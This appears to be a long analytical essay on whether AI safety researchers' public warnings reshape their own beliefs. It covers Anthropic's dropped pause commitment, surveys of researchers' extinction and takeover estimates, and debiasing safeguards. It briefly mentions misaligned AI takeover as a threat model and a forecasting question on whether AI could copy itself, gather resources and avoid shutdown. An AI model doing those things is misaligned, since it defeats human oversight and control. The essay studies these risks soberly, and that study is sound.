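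The signatories were not all safety researchers, and they chose to sign, so colleagues who had given up on the idea would be missing. They also asked only for the option to slow down. We can't tell from a 2026 statement whether some of them thought the idea was hopeless in 2023.

Dario Amodei's position is harder to interpret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also wants AI development to slow down and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI wants to pace development too.

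Amodei has clearly not concluded that all slowing is impossible. His company's public argument may constrain him somewhat, since a company that has told governments they must stay ahead of China can't easily propose anything that would let China catch up. But someone who sincerely feared a Chinese lead would write the same essay. So far there is no good evidence that the China argument changed what safety staff believe about slowing down.

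### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is a counterexample, because the company made a prominent promise and then dropped it. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons required stronger protection against misuse and theft.

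Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that there was an exception. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent protection.

On 24 February 2026, the company removed the commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular reports on the risks from its models and a public list of safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments.

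Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But these tests could not show that the risk was high either, which made it difficult to persuade other companies or governments to act.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
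- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, for example, would probably require help from national security agencies.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it made no sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". He later signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which is consistent with that view because its signatories asked for joint action.

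Critics mainly objected to how the company had used the promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that abandoning the commitment openly was better than quietly breaking it later. But he argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which made it harder to trust the company and harder for AI companies and governments to coordinate. Oliver Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to regulation.

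Critics also quoted Evan Hubinger, who had once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Hubinger replied that he had meant only that the policy stated those conditions, not that they would never change. Drake Thomas, who also works at Anthropic, thought the quotation was a poor example but accepted much of the wider charge. He believed that many employees, himself included, had shown poor judgement by making the policy sound far more ironclad than it was.

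Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they preferred honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without becoming more open in return.

Schimmelfennig's account suggests why the promise did not hold. Anthropic had an audience that remembered the promise and objected loudly. But the policy contained an exception, Anthropic could rewrite the policy, and critics could not do the company as much harm as falling behind would. By July Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy.

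The promise affected what people at Anthropic worked on. The company says it led to better systems for blocking dangerous biological and chemical requests, which it began using in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, thinks it also directed security work towards preventing the theft of models, possibly taking effort away from more ordinary protections. This is some of the clearest evidence that a public position changed safety staff's priorities. It is uncertain whether the change was harmful, and Karnofsky is unsure whether all the effort on blocking dangerous requests was worth it.

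The promise may also have put pressure on what staff believed. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, so the company had a strong reason to decide that the model hadn't crossed it. Karnofsky felt this pressure, though he doesn't think it led to unreasonable judgements. A public commitment like this, meant as a serious response to danger, could make staff underestimate the danger, even if none of them had ever argued that it was small.

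Anthropic's public message may have contributed to one of its reasons for the change. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz pointed out that Amodei had opened many of his essays by dismissing a pause. If those essays helped make a pause politically unthinkable, the company was later responding to a political climate it had helped create. This could happen without anyone changing their beliefs or fearing to seem inconsistent, so it differs from both blowback and entrapment. However, Anthropic has also lobbied for some safety laws, and nobody has measured how much Amodei's essays influenced politicians.

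Nine months after dropping its promise, Anthropic stopped releasing new advanced models anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei announced the pause on 30 November to let safety and security measures keep up with development. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports growing criticism from AI safety advocates at the time, so concern for its reputation may have influenced the company after all. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. It is too early to say whether this pause will qualify, but the company's shares rose on the news, which suggests that investors did not expect a large cost.

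## What surveys of AI safety researchers show

Outsiders rarely see researchers' diaries or internal memos, so most evidence about the field's private beliefs comes from surveys that don't name respondents. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* and the warnings that followed it are the obvious message to compare the answers with. If researchers had absorbed that message, they should rank extinction by misaligned AI first and want more effort spent on preventing it.

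### The 2026 survey of the field's leaders

In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed attendees of its Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work. Fifty-nine of them agreed to share their answers publicly.

The first question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question doesn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. It also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and another respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The 25% is therefore not these leaders' estimate of the probability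 that AI will kill everyone.

The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing the work better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers use it. The median date for a 50% chance of this was 2033. The earliest answer was 2027, the year in the title of *AI 2027*, and the latest was 2045. Several people said they would have given earlier dates for desk jobs alone.

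The organisers then asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into addressing various dangers than it does now, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent dictatorship, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14.

These leaders take the danger that misaligned AI could kill everyone seriously, but they wanted the extra effort to go to a threat that hardly features in the best-known public warnings. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers who keep repeating the misalignment warning become surer of it and ask for more work on it. The leaders don't all seem to have absorbed the softer message about terrorists either. One respondent wanted less spent on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies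 would probably deal with it.

The wide spread of risk estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, since the extinction statement left the probability open.

The −0.14 is also small. If all 59 people answered, it amounts to eight of them choosing one step below "the same" while the other answers averaged "the same". With a typical spread of answers, chance could easily produce an average that far from zero. The average also combines opposing views, since people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. Someone who thinks misalignment is the greatest danger could still answer "less" if they think it already gets most of the money. One respondent said their answers focused on which problems seemed most neglected.

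Respondents could also pick up to three sub-fields that should get significantly more resources. They most often picked advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. People who spend their time campaigning may have come to overrate it, or they may equally have concluded that politics is now the main obstacle.

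### Politicians' understanding and the summit's memos

One leader who responded to the survey, however, wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover because it was an important threat and "potentially more legible to politicians and the public". This respondent's view of how much effort the threat deserves depended partly on how it sounds to outsiders. That is close to public messages feeding back into researchers' beliefs, though the respondent may simply have thought that money achieves more where politicians will listen.

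Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected more broadly in a comment under the published results that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had then given them a reading list. Several widely read memos on the list, by some of the community's most prominent members, argued for prioritising the risk of AI-enabled human takeover. The organisers then polled the attendees and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. Kulveit guessed that the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Kulveit also found the question about resources confusing, since some people had probably asked for more of everything while others assumed a fixed budget.

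The organiser who replied accepted that the summit selected for certain views and confirmed that some attendees had taken the survey after seeing the agenda and the memos. But the organisers had highlighted particular memos only at the start, and soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Attendees voted heavily for memos about the risks of AI that does what its owners want, and some of the memos highlighted at first did less well. Before the summit, the organiser had also heard people disagree about how the field spent its resources, which was part of the reason for the survey. The organiser thought many attendees had probably answered before reading much, but did not have full data. They considered the effect real but smaller than Kulveit implied.

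The organisers could settle part of this by comparing people who answered before the memos went up with those who answered afterwards. If the later group gave much more weight to human takeover, a few weeks of reading had changed the views of some of the field's most experienced people, through either cue-taking or honest persuasion. That would weaken the survey as evidence against feedback, since the leaders might have ignored the old public message only because they had picked up a newer internal one. It would not show that the public message had influenced them, because the memos were for insiders.

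Another critic listed groups whose thinking differs from the summit's core, including MIRI, PauseAI, academic machine-learning researchers and Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented. Somebody else pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety, so leaders who are surveyed will tend to predict early dates for AGI.

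### Earlier surveys of the field

The field's leaders disagreed about threat models well before 2026. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) reported answers from 75 of the 135 researchers they had approached at leading safety and governance organisations in August 2020. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely it was that each of five scenarios was responsible. The most famous scenario came from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a single hostile system quickly becomes able to take over the world. Two others also involved misaligned AI, and the remaining two were war and deliberate misuse.

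The median probabilities for the five scenarios were close, ranging from 10% to 12.5%. "Other scenarios" got 20%, and most of those that respondents described had no public write-up. Median confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. A good part of what these researchers feared was therefore missing from the public message, which is not what we would expect if they had taken their views from it.

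Most respondents (69%) said they had lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario since their first year in the field. The field had discussed this scenario far more than the others, so estimates for it should have risen most if repetition made people believe a story. Clarke and colleagues note that some respondents may have lowered their estimate only because other disasters now seemed likely to happen first. Respondents also had to recall their earlier views, which people often misremember. Still, the result is some evidence that researchers can join a field because of a famous story and later find it less likely.

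Rob Bensinger, whose job at MIRI involved speaking for the field, overestimated how alarmed safety researchers were. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of unsolved technical safety problems permanently ruining much of the future above 10%. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description gave an answer above 10% to a similar question. Bensinger thought this partly reflected changes in the field since the prediction, but it also cast doubt on the prediction itself.

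These surveys can't be combined to show a trend because they asked different groups of people different questions. Clarke and colleagues asked about the causes of an imagined catastrophe, Bensinger asked how likely a catastrophe was, and the summit's organisers asked where additional effort should go.

### Researchers outside AI safety

The 2024 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts published in 2026, covered 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that 72% wanted safety research to have more priority. In the 2023 survey, the median answer to one version of the extinction question was only 5%. Opinions may have changed in a year, but the 2023 survey included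 several versions of the question, so the two figures may not be comparable.

Another large survey from 2024 seems to contradict this. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, and another 4% mentioned alignment and control. Malicious use, other misuse and misinformation each came up about three times as often as existential risk.

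Over half of the experts surveyed see at least a 10% chance of disaster, but only 3% worry most about it. These results are compatible, because a researcher may see a 10% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. But campaigners can quote just the first number to show that experts are terrified, or just the second to show that they are calm.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 survey framed its question about extinction, and O'Donovan and colleagues likewise object that asking for a probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of seeing the risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replied that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the survey's methods were. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the 2023 respondents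 gave a median date of 2047 for human-level AI, but that other wordings produced very different dates. When the same survey asked about the full automation of all occupations, the median was 2116.

The difference between the summit's 25% and the AI researchers' 10% can't safely be attributed to messaging, because people who already thought the danger was high had more reason to go into safety, and the questions differed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The article appeared two months after Jacob Coxon's warning, but a single round of answers can't show whether anyone had changed their mind.

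### Two attempts to measure a change of mind

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings, including a sober one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Opinions moved slightly towards concern after the warnings, but not by enough to rule out chance.

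Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. The survey also included very few safety researchers, probably seven, since their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh. On a five-point scale of agreement, they averaged 1.57 for the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, while academics averaged 3.27. Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety literature, since 63% of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would all seek things like self-preservation. But people who are worried also have more reason to read that literature.

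*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports larger changes in a general audience. In March 2026, Nate Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard, and Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. They surveyed the audience anonymously with the same questions before and after the event, and matched the two sets of answers for 89 people.

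| How much people already knew | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The hour-long session changed newcomers' estimates much more than those of people who knew the subject. This fits the idea that public messages influence a field mainly through its recruits. The result for experts is uncertain, though, because even if they had a 22% chance of raising their estimate, like the group above them, there would be an 8% chance that none of the ten did. The experts also classified themselves, there was no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

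Field and Kestin both measured how messages affect the people who receive them. Safety researchers who write the messages are in a different position because they have to search for the arguments themselves.

### Publications and the community's culture

Researchers' choice of topics may reveal more about their beliefs than their survey answers do. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. About 35% were on interpretability, 19% on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18% on alignment training. Catastrophic risks were almost absent, although they motivate the field's public case. The gap between message and practice may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the categories mostly describe methods. Someone who fears extinction may well write an interpretability paper that never mentions it. Conferences also reward measurable results,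 and much of the field's discussion of catastrophe takes place on forums and in reports.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues, traces how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, and how their shared ideas then spread through channels such as career advice, forums and prizes. An epistemic culture is a community's habits for producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. Princeton CITP says that AI safety's epistemic culture combines moral convictions with claims of knowledge, and that outsiders need to understand the culture to judge those claims.

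This helps to explain why Kulveit's complaint about the summit may apply more widely. If a newcomer's career adviser, favourite forum and prize judges all share a view of the danger, the newcomer can easily mistake it for several independent judgements. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* adds limited evidence that outside checks are rare. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. But Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately studied one community in depth, without a comparison group, so they can describe the channels through which a simplified message could return to researchers, but not how much any researcher would have believed without those channels.

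### A study that could show cause

None of these surveys can distinguish researchers who became alarmed by giving many speeches from those who gave many speeches because they were already alarmed. Telling them apart would require a study that follows the same researchers over time and varies what they say in public.

The study could begin with an identically worded questionnaire every three months. Participants would give separate probabilities for misaligned AI takeover, human takeover and misuse, divide an imaginary $100 million among the three, and explain their reasoning in a few sentences. A fixed sum would avoid the confusion Kulveit noticed. An outside organisation would have to hold the codes that link each person's answers, because the field is so small that colleagues could often identify one another from a job title.

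The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys a standing panel of AI experts at regular intervals. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, shows why such a study must be careful with its wording. The institute had asked what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. Its report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after readers complained.

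Next, the organisers would assign communication tasks at random. One group would brief a legislator's aide on terrorists misusing AI, another would brief the aide on loss of control, and a third would write a technical summary with all the caveats. Some participants would do this once and others every month for a year, to find out whether the effects accumulate. The organisers would compare the groups' estimates straight after the first task, a month later and six months later.

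The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation of people's estimates and d is the difference the organisers want to detect. The two constants give an 80% chance of finding a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Risk estimates in the summit survey had a standard deviation of about 24 points. To detect a difference of 7 points, like the one between the two sides' factual beliefs at the debating tournaments, the study would need about 184 people per group. Three groups would need about 550 people, equal to half of the field's estimated 1,100 posts.

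Asking for everyone's estimate beforehand makes this much more practical because it reduces the number of people needed. If people's answers three months apart have a correlation of 0.9, which is only a guess, the organisers can multiply the required group size by 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. Each group would then need only about 35 people.

Nobody can assign a major public warning at random, but the organisers can randomly choose the week in which each person answers. Some people would then answer just before an open letter or book comes out and others just after, with little change in AI in between. The *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July 2026 would have been a good opportunity, as would the warnings that September. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible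 loss of control very soon. Repeating the summit survey now would mix the effects of the statement and the warnings with those of ten months of progress in AI. Even with better timing, a change in people's answers after Christiano's warning might be a sensible response to an expert's sincere opinion. The random writing tasks avoid this problem because participants learn nothing new about what anyone else believes.

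The organisers could also analyse the participants' private written reasons to check whether a condition that someone left out of a briefing in March had disappeared from their own reasoning by September. They could use the method from *Why They Disagree*, in which Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down arguments about AI from podcast interviews into their premises, including unstated ones. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. Koçak, Puranam and Truong caution that people's public arguments may not reflect how they reached their opinions.

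## Safeguards and the evidence for them

No study has tested safeguards that might keep AI safety researchers' public messages from distorting their own beliefs, so the evidence has to come from other fields. Lawyers are a useful comparison for researchers who do advocacy, because they argue one side for a living and eventually learn the outcome of the case.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

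Before briefing a legislator, a policy officer could write down the weakest points in the briefing. People preparing to argue look mostly for points on their own side, and writing the list makes them look for points on the other side too. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested this with 98 MBA students, who negotiated in pairs over a collision. One student in each pair played a motorcyclist who wanted $100,000, and the other played the driver of the car. Both read the same 27 pages about the accident and guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and each was charged $5,000 in imaginary legal fees every five minutes.

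Half of the pairs first received a note asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case. Without the note, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged $21,783 more than the drivers', a large gap when the award was only $30,560. With the note, the gap was $4,676, and 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% without it. With only 49 pairs, the size of the improvement is uncertain. Based on the standard errors, the note could have narrowed the gap by anything from about $3,000 to $31,000.

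Besides asking for a list, the note warned motorcyclists that awards were often lower than they expected, and drivers that awards were often higher, so some students may have just moved their guesses in that direction. But in earlier experiments by two of the same researchers, telling people about the bias made no difference. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

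Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, gave a modified version of the case to 468 law students, who played the lawyers. Among students who had not listed weaknesses, the two sides' predictions of the award differed by $8,172, though this could have been chance. Students who had listed weaknesses showed no bias in their predictions. When asked what a fair settlement would be, the two sides were about $16,000 apart whether or not they had listed weaknesses. If AI safety researchers are similar, the exercise might improve their estimate of how likely bioterrorism is without changing their opinion of how much money should go to preventing it.

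Asking people why they might fail has also failed to reduce overconfidence among practising lawyers. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 lawyers how likely they were to achieve their minimum goal in a real case they expected to go to trial. Their average estimate was 64%, but only 57% succeeded. Some of the lawyers had first been asked for reasons they might fail, and their average confidence was 64.3%, the same as everyone else's. The study was large enough to rule out a drop of more than about four points, roughly half of the lawyers' overconfidence. Lawyers with more than ten years' experience did no better than the rest.

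These lawyers had clients and reputations at stake, which may have made them harder to influence. They had probably also thought about their weak points already, so they may have learned nothing new from the question. A campaigner who has defended one position for ten years is more like them than like the students. The exercise is easy enough to try before any new briefing, but there is little reason to expect it to protect veteran campaigners.

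Forming an opinion before taking a side may help more. In an earlier study, Babcock and colleagues found that students who read the evidence before learning which side they would argue showed no bias. A policy organisation could do the same by asking its staff to write down their own estimates before it chooses a public position. This works only for new questions, since most people who join a campaign already know what it stands for.

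### Considering the opposite and explaining oneself to others

A related technique is for people to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, found that telling people to do this reduced bias in how they read new evidence more than telling them to be as fair as possible. A researcher who finds a new test of AI capabilities convincing could ask whether it would have seemed as well designed if the model had failed.

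Later results are mixed. A preregistered experiment published in 2023 produced little evidence that considering the opposite made people seek out more opposing information or judge it more fairly.

People may also think more carefully if they expect to explain their reasoning to someone. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this in 1999 and found that the effect depends heavily on the circumstances. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability does so only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Lerner and Tetlock add that it helps if the audience is well informed and cares more about how people reached a decision than which decision they reached.

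People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards its opinion, which is another case of audience tuning. If they have already committed to a position, they look for ways to defend it. Holding a spokesperson accountable by having a hostile interviewer ask them to justify last year's slogan could therefore strengthen self-persuasion.

A better safeguard would be for a policy organisation to tell an analyst at the start of a project that two outsiders, chosen later at random, will question the reasoning before anyone decides on a public position. The outsiders would need to know enough to find mistakes. They might also have to come from another field, because AI safety is so small that an analyst can often guess what a respected colleague thinks. These requirements make the safeguard hard to arrange, and it is less certain to work on experienced advocates than on participants in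 short experiments.

### Recording estimates before people discuss them

Groups can limit copying by collecting everyone's estimate anonymously before discussion begins. This matters because people who have learned from one another also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n people's estimates are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

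n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If ten researchers' estimates have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 1.8 independent estimates (10/5.5). Collecting the estimates before a meeting would raise this to about 3.6 if it reduced the correlation to 0.2, but it could not remove mistakes that everyone had already picked up from the same forum post.

In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions and let some of them see other people's answers between rounds. Those students gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but their average answer became no more accurate.

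Seeing other people's estimates can help, though. In a 2017 study, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that groups became more accurate when everyone had the same number of contacts. When one person was connected to everybody else, the others tended to move towards that person's estimate, whether it was better or worse than theirs. AI safety has a few forecasters whom many people follow, so it is probably closer to the second kind of group.

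The Delphi method uses both independence and discussion. Participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, sometimes with reasons, and then answer again. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies of the method and found that it beat a simple average of individual answers in 12 comparisons, lost in two and tied in two. Its main drawbacks are that it takes up a coordinator's time and slows the decision.

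Researchers would also help listeners avoid double counting if they reported an estimate based only on their own analysis alongside their overall view. But people may not know where their opinions came from, as one respondent to the 2022 survey about deference discovered.

A dated record would at least stop researchers from relying on memory. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues contacted the lawyers after their cases had ended, without reminding them of the goals they had originally given. About 66% said they had achieved their minimum goal, but judged by their original answers, 57% had.

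Scored forecasts go further by comparing recorded estimates with what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, typical superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so the forecasts score 0.95 and 0.84, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

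Such scores can expose a shared error about the pace of AI, but they are less useful for deciding whose views on extinction to trust. The institute found little relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Scoring can also encourage copying, because a group's average estimate is usually more accurate than most of its members' own estimates. Organisers can avoid this by scoring the estimates people gave before they saw anyone else's. Even then, rewards for accuracy may not remove self-persuasion, since a prize ten times as large made little difference to the debaters.

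### Keeping the caveats with the message

A researcher who posts that AI "could kill us all" could link to a full estimate that gives a probability, the outcomes it covers, the time period, the conditions and the date of the last revision. A new colleague could then check what the researcher believes instead of inferring it from the slogan.

Journalists seem willing to print some caveats. After their study of health press releases, the Cardiff researchers ran a randomised trial with 312 releases from nine British press offices. When a release warned that a study could not establish cause and effect, 20% of the news stories included such a warning, while stories based on other releases practically never did. But press offices didn't always use the version they were assigned, and comparing releases by assignment gives only 15% against 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. There was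 no sign that journalists ignored the more cautious releases. Even in the first comparison, four in five stories based on releases with the warning left it out, so the caveat also needs to be in the message itself.

Public messages can convey uncertainty through calibrated language, in which probability words have fixed meanings. The IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "unlikely" as one below 33%. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. People's answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could consult its definitions. They understood the sentences better when the numerical range appeared beside the words. A later study by Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages.

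If readers treat AI forecasts the same way, a researcher who calls extinction "very unlikely" and means 5% may alarm them more than intended, while one who calls it "very likely" may alarm them less. "Could" is worse, because it has no agreed range. A number would help, but others can apply it to a different event, as when ControlAI's banner presented Amodei's estimate of a catastrophe as an estimate of extinction. The number, the outcome and the period therefore need to be in the same sentence. Some researchers may dislike giving a precise figure for something they can barely estimate, in which case a range is more honest.

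Dated corrections take little effort and show colleagues when an estimate changed. METR and the AI Futures Project have published clarifications, though journalists don't always notice them. A correction may still protect the field if researchers read it and not just the news, but nobody has measured how many do.

### A proposed code for AI safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a July 2026 paper by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, proposes eight principles for research. Researchers would publish their data and methods, report failed experiments, and make no claim stronger than their evidence. They would also keep a register of what they don't know and explain what a result does not imply. Another team would try to disprove major safety claims. Early ideas would need little more than a clear label as conjecture, while claims used to justify releasing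 a model or making a policy would have to meet almost every requirement.

The code also covers evidence that is too dangerous to publish, such as the secret biosecurity findings raised in the dispute over *Propaganda or Science*. A committee with at least one outside member would publicly record that evidence had been withheld and why, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. In some cases vetted outsiders could examine the material, which would meet part of 1a3orn's demand that trusted critics see any secret evidence used to support new laws.

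Navaie has tested only whether people can score research papers against the principles. One person scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle, and a second scored three of the same papers. The two agreed on 83% of their 24 shared scores. Agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, after adjusting for chance and giving larger disagreements more weight. With so few papers, the true level of agreement could be quite different.

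All eight papers scored 0 for full reporting and for keeping track of uncertainty. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero, but the published scores for it average about 0.6 out of 2. The eighth principle is also defined inconsistently. Under its first description, researchers should separate speculation from fact and use devil's advocates, which could help directly against feedback. In the scoring system, they should instead explain what their claims mean for decisions.

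*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* describes the code as "not a validated intervention" until it has been through further trials. In the last of these trials, a conference, funder or laboratory would adopt the rules for some projects and compare them with others done under existing norms. Navaie admits that a company that adopted the code alone would take on its burdens while competitors moved faster. One suggested answer is for funders to spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. This seems the best part to try first, because a single funder could do it without the rest of the field. But the code covers only research, so it would do little about simplified claims in podcasts or private briefings.

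### Separating campaigns from research

An organisation can give its campaigners and researchers different managers and budgets to stop a public message from steering research. A funder can decide how much to spend on each threat model before asking which ones politicians understand best. Researchers must also be free to publish results that embarrass the campaigners.

Investment banks offer a rough comparison. In the early 2000s, American regulators found that some banks' analysts had publicly recommended shares they criticised in private emails, partly to win the companies' business for their banks. New rules separated analysts from bankers and stopped bankers from influencing analysts' pay. Ohad Kadan and colleagues reported in 2009 that analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares. But they were still reluctant to criticise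 those companies, and analysts' recommendations overall became less informative to investors.

Safety researchers rarely have such a direct financial reason to repeat a message, so separation might help them less. They would also lose useful criticism from officials, who sometimes notice flaws in an argument. Small organisations may not be able to afford two sets of staff. The case for separation is strongest at large funders and AI companies, where a public message can influence many projects at once.

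### Working with people who disagree

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which 22 people from two camps, one worried and one sceptical, worked together to find out why they disagreed. By the end, the worried group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

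The participants discussed each other's arguments and looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and could change their minds. Neither camp moved substantially towards the other. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the camps.

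The project found more agreement over a longer period. The worried group put the chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Severe harm included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about how soon and in what way AI would cause harm, which a public argument over whether AI is dangerous could easily hide.

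The collaboration mostly failed to change minds, perhaps because both sides had already considered the arguments well, or because they were too attached to their positions to listen. It is more promising as a way to keep assumptions visible, because each camp had to say what evidence would change its view. A funder could use the resulting questions to choose research that both camps would find informative. But such collaborations take many hours of skilled people's time, which the field may not want to spend on a disagreement that will probably persist.

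### What candour cannot fix

David Manheim fears that newcomers to AI safety inherit a diluted version of the field's beliefs by mistake. This could no longer happen if everyone in the field said publicly what they believed, and researchers would also get better information from their colleagues' public statements. However, nobody has compared the later beliefs of researchers at organisations that speak bluntly in public with those of similar researchers at more careful ones.

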